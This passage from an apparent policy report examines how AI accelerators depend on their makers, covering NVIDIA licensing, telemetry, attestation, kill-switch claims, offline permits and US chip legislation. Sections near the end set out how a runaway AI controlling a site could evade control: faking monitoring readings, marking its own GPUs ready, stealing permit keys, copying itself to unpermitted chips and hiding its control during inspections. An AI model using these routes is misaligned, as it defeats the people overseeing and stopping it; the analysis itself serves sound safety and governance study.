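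**UFM** includes a subnet manager for the InfiniBand network. If UFM stopped at expiry, restarted servers couldn't rejoin the network until staff started OpenSM on another machine. The site would also lose UFM's monitoring and fault-finding tools.

**VMware vSphere** is a widely used hypervisor, the software that runs VMs. When a physical server's licence expires, the server disconnects from vCenter, the program that manages all the servers together. VMs that are already running carry on, but nobody can switch on a VM that is off. Version 9 also treats a licence as expired if the customer hasn't reported its usage to VMware's owner, Broadcom, for 180 days. An isolated site can report by carrying files in and out, as long as Broadcom still accepts them.

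| Product | Running jobs | New jobs | Administration | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vGPU for Compute | Slow to an idle level when the grace period ends | Full speed for 20 minutes after a VM starts, then idle level | Still works | NVIDIA's documents |
| Rest of AI Enterprise, including NIM | Continue | Start from stored files | No new downloads or support | NVIDIA's documents and the products' design |
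| Run:ai | Probably continue | Uncertain | Cloud version unavailable after a cut-off | Inferred from the design |
| Base Command Manager | Probably continue | Probably start on servers that are still up | May stop, and restarted servers may not return | Inferred from the design |
| UFM | Probably continue | Probably start on servers that are still connected | May stop, though OpenSM can replace the subnet manager | Inferred from the design |
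| VMware vSphere | Continue | Can't start in a VM that is off | vCenter loses control of the servers | vSphere's licensing rules |

When one licence expires, it can also disrupt software covered by another. Many sites probably run NVIDIA's licence server as a VM on vSphere. If the vSphere licence expired and that VM then shut down, nobody could switch it on again. The vGPU VMs could not renew their leases and would slow down within days, even if their own licence file had years left.

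A site can avoid this by installing the licence server on a physical machine, which NVIDIA allows, or by keeping a standby copy outside vSphere. It can also choose a different hypervisor, such as KVM, which is open source and part of Linux. According to NVIDIA, vGPU works on KVM. KVM itself doesn't check for a licence, so the site would have one fewer expiry date to track.

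## Do accelerators report to their maker or ask its permission?

Licensed vGPU software needs regular permission from NVIDIA's licensing system to keep working at full speed. An ordinary GPU doesn't need this permission, but monitoring software can send measurements of the GPU's condition to NVIDIA's cloud, and attestation software can use the company's servers to confirm that the GPU is genuine and has the right firmware.

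The reference machine can run its model without reporting to its maker or asking permission. But NVIDIA announced in November 2026 that it will soon require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its monitoring service.

### Monitoring that stays on site

The simplest monitoring tool is nvidia-smi, which comes with the driver. When an administrator runs it, it gets each GPU's temperature, power use, memory use and recent errors from the driver and prints them. It can also change some settings, such as the power limit, and reset a GPU. All of this happens inside the server.

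A site with hundreds of GPUs needs constant monitoring, which NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) provides. Its main program, the host engine, runs in the background on each server, where it collects measurements, checks for signs of failing parts and can run test calculations on idle GPUs. Other programs at the site can then gather the results from every server. Many sites store them in Prometheus, an open-source database for measurements, and draw graphs from it.

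An isolated site can use both tools indefinitely because neither needs a connection to NVIDIA. If DCGM stops, the GPUs keep working, but staff lose warnings they may not get elsewhere, such as NVSwitch errors on the B200.

### What Fleet Intelligence sends to NVIDIA

Fleet Intelligence is a free service that lets owners of data-centre GPUs monitor all their machines on a website run by NVIDIA. The customer installs a small program, called the agent, on each server. The agent takes many of its measurements from DCGM and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud.

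According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* (2026), the agent records each GPU's power, temperature, clock speed, memory, errors and utilisation. It also tracks the server's processors, disks and network, along with the NVIDIA driver, CUDA, InfiniBand and containers. The website shows each machine's driver, CUDA and Linux versions, and keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting (NVIDIA, 2026).

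These lists don't include prompts, model weights or the text a model produces. But anyone who could read the measurements from a secret site would know how many GPUs it had, when they were busy and perhaps when the site was training a model.

NVIDIA says the agent is "read-only", meaning it doesn't change the server's configuration. Customers can check this in the published source code, and they can write sample data to a local file to see what the agent collects. But the manual's command for starting the agent by hand uses administrator rights, so the limit comes from how NVIDIA wrote the program. A later version could do more, and cautious operators would read the changes before installing it.

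The agent doesn't send data to NVIDIA until an administrator enrols it by creating a token on NVIDIA's website and entering it on the server. The agent then exchanges the token for the credentials it needs to send data. The "unenroll" command deletes the credentials and stops the reports, according to NVIDIA's *Usage*.

Reports differ on whether NVIDIA itself sees the data. The technology site TechCrunch wrote that Fleet Intelligence "does not provide data directly to Nvidia", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. But NVIDIA describes an agent that streams data to a cloud service NVIDIA manages. TechCrunch may have meant that the data belongs to the customer's account and that NVIDIA's staff don't routinely look at it. However, NVIDIA also writes that the service will collect anonymous fault data from all its users,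 which NVIDIA plans to use to predict failures.

### What a site loses when the link is cut

The agent only takes readings, and no model's calculations pass through it. If the connection to NVIDIA fails, the GPUs carry on as before and the site loses only the services that NVIDIA's cloud provides:

| Service | After a cut-off |
|---|---|
| Current temperature, power use and errors | Still available from nvidia-smi, DCGM and the agent itself |
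| One view of every machine | Lost, but staff can build their own with Prometheus |
| Alerts by email or Slack | Lost, but staff can set up their own alerts |
| Past measurements | Out of reach on NVIDIA's website, so staff need their own records |
| Advice on how to fix a fault | Lost |
| Daily check of each GPU's firmware | Lost, unless the site runs its own check |

NVIDIA's agent has an "offline mode" for sites without a network, in which it collects data for a set time and writes it to files. It can also pass its measurements to Prometheus, or run a quick health check and print the result. A site that never connects to the cloud may therefore still find the agent useful, although DCGM alone would cover most of the site's needs.

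### How a GPU proves what it is

The GPU's start-up check stops it from running firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed, but the result isn't visible outside the chip. A hospital that rents a GPU in a data centre can't inspect the machine, and the cloud provider could be mistaken or dishonest about it. Attestation gives the hospital evidence it can check for itself.

The program that checks the evidence is called a verifier. An attestation works like this:

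1. **Device key.** During manufacture, each GPU receives its own private key, which never leaves the chip. NVIDIA signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. **Challenge.** The verifier sends the GPU a random number, called a nonce.
3. **Signed measurements.** The GPU writes a report containing hashes of its firmware and settings, adds the nonce and signs the report. The signing key is one that its certificate vouches for.
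4. **Certificate check.** The verifier checks the signature, then follows the chain of certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate, which it already trusts.
5. **Revocation check.** The verifier asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has withdrawn any of these certificates, for example because someone had extracted a private key from a chip.
6. **Reference values.** The verifier obtains files, signed by NVIDIA, that list the correct hashes for this version of the VBIOS and driver. NVIDIA calls such a file a Reference Integrity Manifest.
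7. **Verdict.** The verifier compares the hashes in the report with the correct ones. If everything matches, the GPU passes.

The nonce stops a dishonest provider from recording a report from a good GPU and sending it again after replacing the GPU's firmware. The verifier chooses a new nonce each time, so the recorded report would contain the wrong number.

Fleet Intelligence runs this check daily, or whenever the customer asks. The agent collects the signed report and sends it to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which compares the values and returns a pass or fail. A failure appears on the customer's dashboard, but the agent can't disable the GPU in response.

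According to NVIDIA, Fleet Intelligence can attest only Blackwell GPUs and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It can monitor Hopper GPUs such as the H100 but can't attest them, even though they have attestation hardware. This is probably because Hopper GPUs produce attestation reports only in confidential-computing mode, which most owners don't use. For an H100, NVIDIA's cloud therefore relies on reports from software on the server, and the server's owner could falsify those reports.

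The GPU measures its firmware and some of its settings, but not the model, which is data in its memory. A GPU running a stolen model, or running an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, would still pass attestation as long as its firmware was genuine.

### Attestation without NVIDIA's servers

NVIDIA's Attestation SDK, the open-source software that the agent uses, can also check the evidence on the customer's own machine. This **local verifier** needs the same information as NVIDIA's service, and by default it fetches some of it from NVIDIA over the internet:

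| Step | NVIDIA's service | Local verifier with internet | Local verifier in an isolated site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU signs the report | On the GPU | On the GPU | On the GPU |
| Check of signature and certificates | NVIDIA | The site | The site |
| Revocation check | NVIDIA | The site asks NVIDIA | No current answer |
| Reference values | NVIDIA | The site downloads them | The site uses stored files |
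| Verdict | NVIDIA | The site | The site, without the revocation check |

The reference values change only when the VBIOS or driver changes, so a site with frozen software can download them once and use the same files for years. Its staff have to download the files for their installed versions before the cut-off, along with those for any other version they might install later. They should also check when the certificates NVIDIA used to sign these files expire, because a verifier may reject a file after that.

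A site has to repeat the revocation check regularly because it can't rely on a stored answer for long. NVIDIA's server signs each answer and limits how long it is valid, since NVIDIA may withdraw a certificate after the answer is issued. An isolated site has to skip the check or accept an out-of-date answer.

This is a small loss for GPUs the site already owns, because the staff know where they came from and can see whether anyone has tampered with them. It matters more for a spare board the site buys from an unfamiliar dealer after the cut-off. A forger might have copied a key from another chip, and the staff would have no way to learn that NVIDIA had revoked it.

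A verifier that can't reach the revocation server may also report a failure for a good GPU. This wouldn't matter on the reference machine, because none of its programs wait for the verifier's result. In confidential-computing mode, however, sites often set up the GPU to do no work until it has passed verification.

### GPUs that wait until someone marks them ready

Confidential computing prevents the people who run a server from reading a customer's data, such as prompts, or copying the model's weights. The customer works inside a virtual machine whose memory the server's processor encrypts, using Intel's TDX or a similar technology from AMD. The GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the virtual machine and blocks the rest of the server from reading its own memory.

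The mode is off by default. The administrator of the physical server can switch it on by changing a setting on the GPU and then resetting the GPU. The reference machine doesn't use the mode.

A GPU in this mode starts in a "not ready" state. The driver loads and nvidia-smi lists the GPU, but CUDA programs fail, usually with error 802. The same error appears when Fabric Manager isn't running, so an administrator who knows only that cause could spend a long time looking in the wrong place.

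The delay gives the customer time to check the GPU before sending it anything secret. The customer's administrator then marks the GPU as ready with a single nvidia-smi command inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA's local verifier can also do this automatically if the GPU passes the check. NVIDIA has no part in the decision, and the command works without proof that the GPU has passed.

An isolated site can therefore use confidential computing. Its staff can attest the GPUs with stored reference files, or mark them as ready without attestation if they trust the hardware. Without attestation, the data stays encrypted, but the staff have no evidence that the GPUs' firmware is correct.

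Automating the check can leave a GPU unusable offline. Suppose a company prepares a virtual machine that runs the verifier at every start and marks the GPU as ready only after a pass. This works in a connected laboratory. In an air-gapped room, the verifier can't reach the revocation server, so it reports a failure and the virtual machine doesn't mark the GPU as ready. If a connected site loses its connection after the GPU passes, the model keeps running until the next restart, because the GPU normally stays ready until then.

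Anyone with administrator rights inside the virtual machine can fix this by changing the start-up script. A site that buys a sealed virtual machine from a software company might not have those rights, and should ask the supplier about them before signing the contract.

Some model developers may also require attestation before a site can use their models. To keep its weights secret, a developer can deliver them encrypted and keep the key on its own server. At each start, the virtual machine sends the server an attestation report and receives the key only if the report passes. The site therefore needs permission to run the model, but from its developer rather than the chip's maker. If the developer's server disappeared, the site couldn't decrypt the weights after a restart, even if it marked the GPU as ready. A site can avoid this by keeping the key server in its own building, if the developer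 allows it, or by using an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Confidential computing would do little by itself to restrain an AI system that had taken over a site, because a system with administrator rights inside the virtual machine could mark its own GPUs as ready. A remote key server would be a greater obstacle, but only at a restart, and only if the system hadn't already copied the decrypted weights elsewhere.

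### From an optional tool to a requirement

NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and said in the same post that its GPUs have no kill switches. The service became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates NVIDIA's technical description of the service to 11 May.

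On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that Fleet Intelligence, until then optional, would be required for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out GPUs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The US Congress was about to question NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China despite export controls. Stanciuc cites two Bloomberg journalists who reported that the requirement and the compliance measures announced with it were a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls.

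NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool is meant to help customers prove the identity and location of their GPUs to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. According to NVIDIA, it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company will also keep sending people to customers' sites to check that the chips are still there.

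#### Who has to use it

NVIDIA's wording covers a fairly small group, with no mention of armies, universities or companies that run GPUs for their own use, in any country. A neocloud sells its services over the internet, so it can easily connect its servers to NVIDIA's cloud. An air-gapped site couldn't connect, but the statement doesn't require it to.

Whether the rule covers American companies' data centres abroad is less clear. Under NVIDIA's phrase, coverage seems to depend on the provider's nationality, which would exempt an American neocloud's data centre in Malaysia. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the rule as applying to some AI data centres outside the United States, which could include that one.

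#### What happens to a provider that doesn't report

NVIDIA hasn't announced a penalty. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company hasn't disclosed an enforcement procedure either, and TecnoAndroid says NVIDIA gave no start date.

Pressure to report will probably come through future sales. NVIDIA could refuse to supply a provider that doesn't report, and governments could use export licences in a similar way. BIS issued rules in November 2026 requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia. He told Martin that the company would promise to use Fleet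 Intelligence if that helped it get approval.

GPUs that a provider already owns should keep working even if the provider stops reporting. In its descriptions of the agent, NVIDIA doesn't mention GPUs slowing down or stopping when the reports stop, and an administrator can stop the agent with one command. A provider that wanted no more chips from NVIDIA would risk little by ignoring the requirement, apart from losing support and facing possible legal trouble after an audit.

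#### How well it can locate a chip

The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", which can stand for a data centre or a country, but the customer assigns each machine to its zone. A dishonest customer could assign a server in Shanghai to a zone called Singapore.

A stronger method measures how long the server takes to answer a message. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses this delay along with other data from the server. NVIDIA hasn't published the details, but the principle is simple. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a message from Singapore to a server in Shanghai and back takes at least

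2 × 3,800 ÷ 200 = 38 milliseconds.

If the reply arrives in two milliseconds, whatever sent it is within 200 kilometres. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network can also cause delays. The GPU also has to sign the reply, or a different computer in Singapore could send it instead.

Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. If the customer had used Fleet Intelligence, the servers would have disappeared from its dashboard when someone unplugged them, and an auditor could have asked why. But Fleet Intelligence couldn't have found them in Shanghai unless somebody there had installed the agent and connected it. Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that "no company alone can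 stop smuggling".

The same weakness limits Fleet Intelligence as a warning system for runaway AI. An AI system that controlled a neocloud's servers could stop the agent, or make it send false temperature and power readings, since NVIDIA describes the GPU as signing its firmware measurements but not this data. NVIDIA would see either a machine that had stopped reporting, which could also result from a broken network cable, or one that appeared normal. Someone would have to visit the building to find out what had happened.

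## Could a maker or a government switch accelerators off from afar?

Fleet Intelligence can show NVIDIA that a GPU has stopped reporting, but it gives the company no way to stop the GPU. In July 2025, Chinese regulators claimed that NVIDIA could stop its GPUs remotely, and summoned the company to explain the chips it was about to sell in China.

### The dispute over the H20

The H20 is a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA designed to stay within US limits on chip exports to China. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a machine remotely.

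The regulators cited unnamed American AI experts for the claim that NVIDIA has mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. They also mentioned a real proposal by US lawmakers to require tracking in chips sold abroad, but it concerned future exports and hadn't moved through Congress. According to Tang, the regulators offered no test of an H20 and no example of a chip that had stopped.

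NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. It soon published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which mostly argues that a kill switch would be a bad idea. NVIDIA's GPUs are used in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and a criminal or a hostile state that learned to operate the switch could turn all of these off. NVIDIA compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

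It also mentions the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 and that let officials read the messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned it. The comparison is a fair warning about building backdoors for officials into chips, but it doesn't show whether the H20 has one.

NVIDIA has a strong motive to tell the truth, because customers everywhere would lose trust in its chips if somebody found a hidden switch. That makes its denial plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The regulators' claim also conflated being able to build a kill switch with having built one. NVIDIA could certainly build one, since it alone signs the firmware, but nobody has shown that it put one in the H20.

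If a laboratory captured a message that made an H20 stop, and other laboratories could repeat the result, that would prove a switch exists and settle the dispute. China has H20s to test, so its engineers could record everything a server sends and receives and look for messages that no program on the server had asked for.

Proving that there is no switch is much harder, because a hidden one might respond only to a message that the testers don't know. NVIDIA could remove much of the doubt by publishing the source code of the GPU's firmware, with instructions that let outsiders compile it into exactly the file that NVIDIA signed. Doubt would remain about the code in the chip's read-only memory and the circuits themselves.

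An isolated site can ignore most of this argument, since no message can reach its GPUs, but it would still have to worry about a hidden timer. The B200's 60-day fault was an accident, but a deliberate timer would look the same to a customer until it ran out.

### What a remote shutdown needs

Someone who wants to switch off a GPU from another country needs a **channel** to it, a **command** that the GPU or its software obeys, and **resistance to removal**, so that the owner can't simply delete whatever receives the command. Several things in a data centre have one or two of these:

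| System | Channel from outside | Command it obeys | Can the site remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| vGPU with licences from NVIDIA's cloud | Yes | In effect, since the driver slows the GPU when NVIDIA doesn't renew the licence | Yes, by running without vGPU |
| Fleet Intelligence | Yes | None, as the agent only takes readings | Yes, with one command |
| The server's management controller | Only if the site connects it to an outside network | Yes, it can cut the server's power for anyone with the password | The site can unplug its network cable |
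| The air-gapped reference machine | None | None that anyone has shown | Nothing to remove |

A GPU has no radio and no internet connection of its own. Any message to it has to pass through the server's network card, operating system and driver, and the site controls all three. In a connected data centre, an administrator who suspected a kill switch could block traffic to the maker's addresses. The network cards are a weaker point, because a DGX B200's BlueField cards sit directly on the network and run firmware that NVIDIA signs. In an air-gapped room, that network has no outside connection.

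The command would also need a signature. Otherwise anybody who worked out its format could turn off other people's GPUs, which is the danger NVIDIA describes. With a signature, the security of every GPU that accepted the command would depend on how well the maker guarded a single signing key.

Most schemes fail because the site can remove the switch, either by deleting the program that listens for the command or by going back to an older version without it. A lasting switch would have to be in firmware or in the chip, where the signature check would stop the owner from removing it.

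Rented GPUs are the exception, because the cloud provider controls the machines remotely and can end a customer's work in seconds. A government with authority over the provider can order it to do so. In July 2026, American lawmakers from both parties proposed a similar power over the most capable AI models. The bill would cover models that cost at least $100 million to train and let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow a model down or shut it off, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). Such an order works only if people at the company are willing and able to carry it out.

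### An update that the site installs itself

A maker can still reach an air-gapped site through the disks that the site's staff carry in. Sites install new firmware to fix faults such as the 60-day hang, and new drivers to run newer software. NVIDIA, on its own initiative or under a secret government order, could add code to its next driver to stop certain GPUs on a certain date.

The GPU would accept the genuine signature, and the staff couldn't read the closed GSP firmware to find the code. Every Blackwell GPU has its own identity, so NVIDIA could send all its customers the same driver with a list of the chips to stop.

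The staff could test the update on one server, but a short test wouldn't reveal a trigger set to go off months later. Setting the server's clock forward might reveal it, unless the firmware counted its own running time. A site with several servers could leave some of them on the old version for a year. This would take little effort and keep part of the site working if the update disabled the other servers.

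If the code was in the GSP firmware, the staff could undo the damage by reinstalling the old driver and the matching Fabric Manager. A change to the VBIOS could be permanent if the update also raised the oldest version that the chip accepts.

This route works best on a site whose staff trust their supplier, and it would probably work only once. After it was discovered, careful customers would stop installing updates, including security fixes. An AI system that had taken over a site would have even less reason to install them.

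### Permits that run out

An owner can defeat any switch that waits for a stop command by blocking messages to the chip. A designer can prevent this by making the chip stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue, so a chip cut off from the network eventually stops working.

Researchers call this **offline licensing**. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a cryptographic mechanism that lets a high-performance chip do calculations only while it has a licence. The chip can stay offline because the licence is a small file that someone can carry in on a disk. NVIDIA's time-limited vGPU licences work similarly, but the driver enforces them, and the owner can replace the driver.

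A simple version would work like this:

1. At the factory, the maker stores the permit issuer's public key in the chip, along with the chip's own identity number and a starting allowance.
2. The chip reduces the allowance as time passes or as it does calculations.
3. Before the allowance runs out, the owner asks the issuer for a new permit.
4. If the issuer agrees, it signs a permit that contains the chip's identity number, a serial number and a new allowance.
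5. The chip checks the signature, checks that the permit is for itself, and checks that the serial number is higher than the last one it accepted. It then adds the allowance.
6. A chip that reaches zero slows down or refuses to work until it gets a valid permit.

The identity number prevents an owner from using one permit on more than one chip, and the serial number prevents anyone from using a permit twice. Firmware signatures differ mainly in that they stay valid forever.

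#### How soon a site would stop

Suppose each permit lasts T days and the site renews every R days. If the issuer cuts the site off at a random moment, the remaining allowance is between T − R and T days, or T − R/2 on average. For 90-day permits renewed every 30 days, that is

90 − 30/2 = 75 days.

With two-day permits renewed daily, the site would stop after about a day and a half. But a two-day failure at the issuer would stop every chip worldwide that used its permits, including those in hospitals. A shorter permit lets the issuer stop chips sooner but leaves less time to fix a failure before they stop, and no choice of T avoids this trade-off.

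The allowance could be measured in time or in work. A time limit needs a clock that the owner can't turn back and that runs while the server is unplugged, so the chip would need a protected power source. A work limit needs only a meter that never runs backwards, but a site could ration its allowance. A permit for 90 days at full load would last 360 days at a quarter of the load, and an army could keep its GPUs idle in peacetime and save the whole allowance for a war.

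#### Would it hold?

O'Gara and colleagues present offline licensing as a possibility that needs more research. The chips would have to resist tampering by well-funded attackers, perhaps including governments. O'Gara and colleagues also list as an open problem how long it would take to build such features into mass-produced chips. Changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

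A maker could move faster by adding the permit check to the firmware of existing chips. This would probably fail against a state, most simply because the owner could decline the update. Every GPU in use today boots with firmware that requires no permit, and its owner may have a copy. The check could bind only owners who installed it, or buyers of new chips shipped with the check in place and older firmware blocked.

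Even then, a government laboratory could attack the chip itself. It could search the signed firmware for a bug, try to restore the allowance counter to an earlier value, or disturb the chip's voltage at the instant it compares a signature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. They are discussing confidential computing, which protects data and doesn't limit use, but the doubt very likely applies to a permit check on today's GPUs too, since it would rely on much the same security hardware.

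The number of chips an attacker can free depends on the kind of attack. A laboratory that has to open each chip and work on it for a day might free a few hundred but would struggle with a hundred thousand, whereas a software exploit that works on one chip works on all of them.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about adding hardware. In one design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip and controls what the chip may do, such as which other chips it can exchange data with. An enclosure around the two destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Someone would have to visit each data centre to fit it, so the owners would have to agree.

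### What American law would require

In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic member of Congress and former particle physicist, was planning a bill that would direct regulators to write rules on tracking exported chips and on preventing unlicensed ones from booting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Reuters described the boot restriction as more complex to build than the tracking. The bill that followed, the Chip Security Act, required only the tracking.

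#### From a study of disabling chips to a clause on kill switches

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in advanced AI chips before export. It also ordered a study of further measures, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objected that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch, which attackers could also use against the same chips sold in America. This overstates the clause, which required only a study, but the worry had some basis because the department could then have required whatever measures it judged appropriate.

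The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill in March 2026, and in June Representative Bill Huizenga, its main Republican sponsor in the House, offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) no longer lists changing a chip's functionality among the methods to study. It also says the section does not direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The section also does not direct the department to require hardware changes for location checks, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

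The Chip Security Act limits how people may interpret the department's instructions, but it doesn't prohibit a manufacturer from choosing to build a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, therefore overstates its effect when it claims that the Act forbids kill switches. Whether the department could still require one under its general powers is a question for lawyers, but it is clear enough that the sponsors don't intend it to.

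#### Ways to comply

Under the June text, a company could satisfy the department in several ways:

- Inspectors could visit the approved site regularly and count the chips.
- An American company that controls and repairs the chips could certify that all of them are accounted for.
- The chip could answer signals from a server at a known location, which would measure the delay.

The department could also accept other methods it finds convincing. An isolated site abroad could use inspections or certificates, which need no network. Rehman (2026), who acknowledges having no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, although surprise inspections would be harder to cheat. With enough warning, an owner could borrow chips for the day of the count.

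Measuring signal delay would locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres), according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Transformer cites an estimate that the checks would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, plus less than $1 million to roll out the firmware update.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. NVIDIA's announcement on 30 November that some foreign cloud providers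 must use Fleet Intelligence makes his account easier to believe.

A location check can't stop a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that a GPU would keep working normally even if someone moved it to another country. But regular signals would give connected chips a permanent channel to an outside server, which is one requirement for a remote shutdown. Opponents who fear a gradual slide from tracking to control therefore have a point, though adding a shutdown command and making the mechanism hard to remove would each take a further decision.

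#### Where the bill stands

By November 2026, the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval negotiators needed to include it in the final version, Eastland reports from unnamed sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The sources said the text had changed very little. Both houses still had to pass the package, and its text was still unpublished, so the exact wording on kill switches was uncertain.

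Foster has announced a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to the Spanish-language news site Infobae. This revives the idea he had to leave out in 2025. Democrats will control the House from January, which should help him get a hearing. Infobae's account doesn't make clear whether a chip in an air-gapped room, with no outside connection, would need a licence. If it wouldn't, the bill would not cover the sites that are hardest to monitor.

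### Could suppliers stop a site whose AI is out of control?

Smuggling is the reason for nearly all of this legislation. O'Gara and colleagues also count losing control of AI systems among the risks that justify research on hardware controls, though they consider misuse and military use more immediate. Suppliers could shut down a site that an AI system had taken over only if five things were true.

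#### Somebody outside finds out in time

Monitoring and attestation would not reliably reveal that an AI system controlled the servers, and the site's own staff might believe everything was normal. A supplier that waited for evidence of a takeover could therefore act too late.

Permits would help here because the issuer could refuse to renew them unless the site proved that people were still in charge, so the issuer wouldn't have to detect the takeover. But someone has to decide what counts as proof, and an AI system hiding its control would presumably behave well during inspections.

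#### The site needs something that only its suppliers can provide

The reference machine does not need ongoing permission to run, and a site that relies on NVIDIA's cloud for vGPU licences can remove vGPU. Offline licensing would build that need into new chips.

The system would not cover any GPU already sold. That gap would shrink only slowly as old chips failed or became too slow to matter, because Blackwell GPUs are still in production.

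#### The suppliers are willing to refuse

A company would be reluctant to shut down a customer's billion-dollar data centre on a suspicion, and a mistake could be very costly. If one American issuer controlled the permits, other governments would object to its power over their industries, and some of their companies would buy Chinese chips instead. Transformer describes the same risk with location tracking, a much smaller imposition.

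Good design could reduce some of these worries. An issuer could require permits only for the large clusters that run the most capable models, and not for medical scanners or games consoles. Five organisations in different countries could each hold part of the signing key, with any three able to issue a permit. A thief then couldn't use a single stolen part, and one hostile government couldn't shut anybody down.

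Armies would still refuse AI that a foreign company or rival ministry could stop, and a government that required permits for everyone else would probably exempt its own forces. Nobody could then remotely stop the AI at the most secretive sites.

#### The AI system can't get round the shortage

An AI might find a flaw in the permit check, steal the issuer's key, or apply for permits in the name of an innocent company. It might also copy itself to chips that need no permit, which would be easy to find for many years.

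An AI system without human helpers would be at a serious disadvantage to a state because it couldn't open a chip and work on the circuits. Permits that a government laboratory could defeat might therefore still restrain a runaway system acting alone, but only if there are no flaws that software alone can exploit. Few complicated products have been free of such flaws.

#### Nothing simpler would work

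Anyone who can reach the building can already cut the power within minutes, even at an air-gapped site. Shutting the accelerators down through the 90-day permit in the example above would take 75 days on average.

Supplier control is therefore useful mainly where nobody willing to stop the site can get to it, for instance because the operator is in another country and refuses to stop or doesn't believe the warning. If a powerful state backs the operator, it could probably defeat the permits too. The remaining cases are private operators in countries whose governments can't or won't step in. Some of the foreign cloud providers that NVIDIA now wants to monitor could be among these, but so far NVIDIA has asked them only to report.

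## How does the dependence differ for AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei accelerators?

When NVIDIA sells a B200 server, the buyer's staff get the administrator passwords and the stored files, so the machine can run for years without NVIDIA. AMD and Huawei supply accelerators in the same way. Google and Amazon designed theirs for their own clouds, where their staff run the machines and customers rent time on them. Google now also sells some, and Amazon plans to.

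An accelerator is **sold** if the customer, or a contractor the customer chose, runs it and holds its software, and **maker-operated** if the maker's staff run it. A maker-operated accelerator can be inside a customer's building, as some of Amazon's are.

### AMD Instinct

AMD's Instinct data-centre GPUs are the closest to NVIDIA's. They use ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. AMD publishes the source code of almost all of ROCm, including the compiler and the libraries that multiply matrices. The kernel driver is also open source and comes with Linux.

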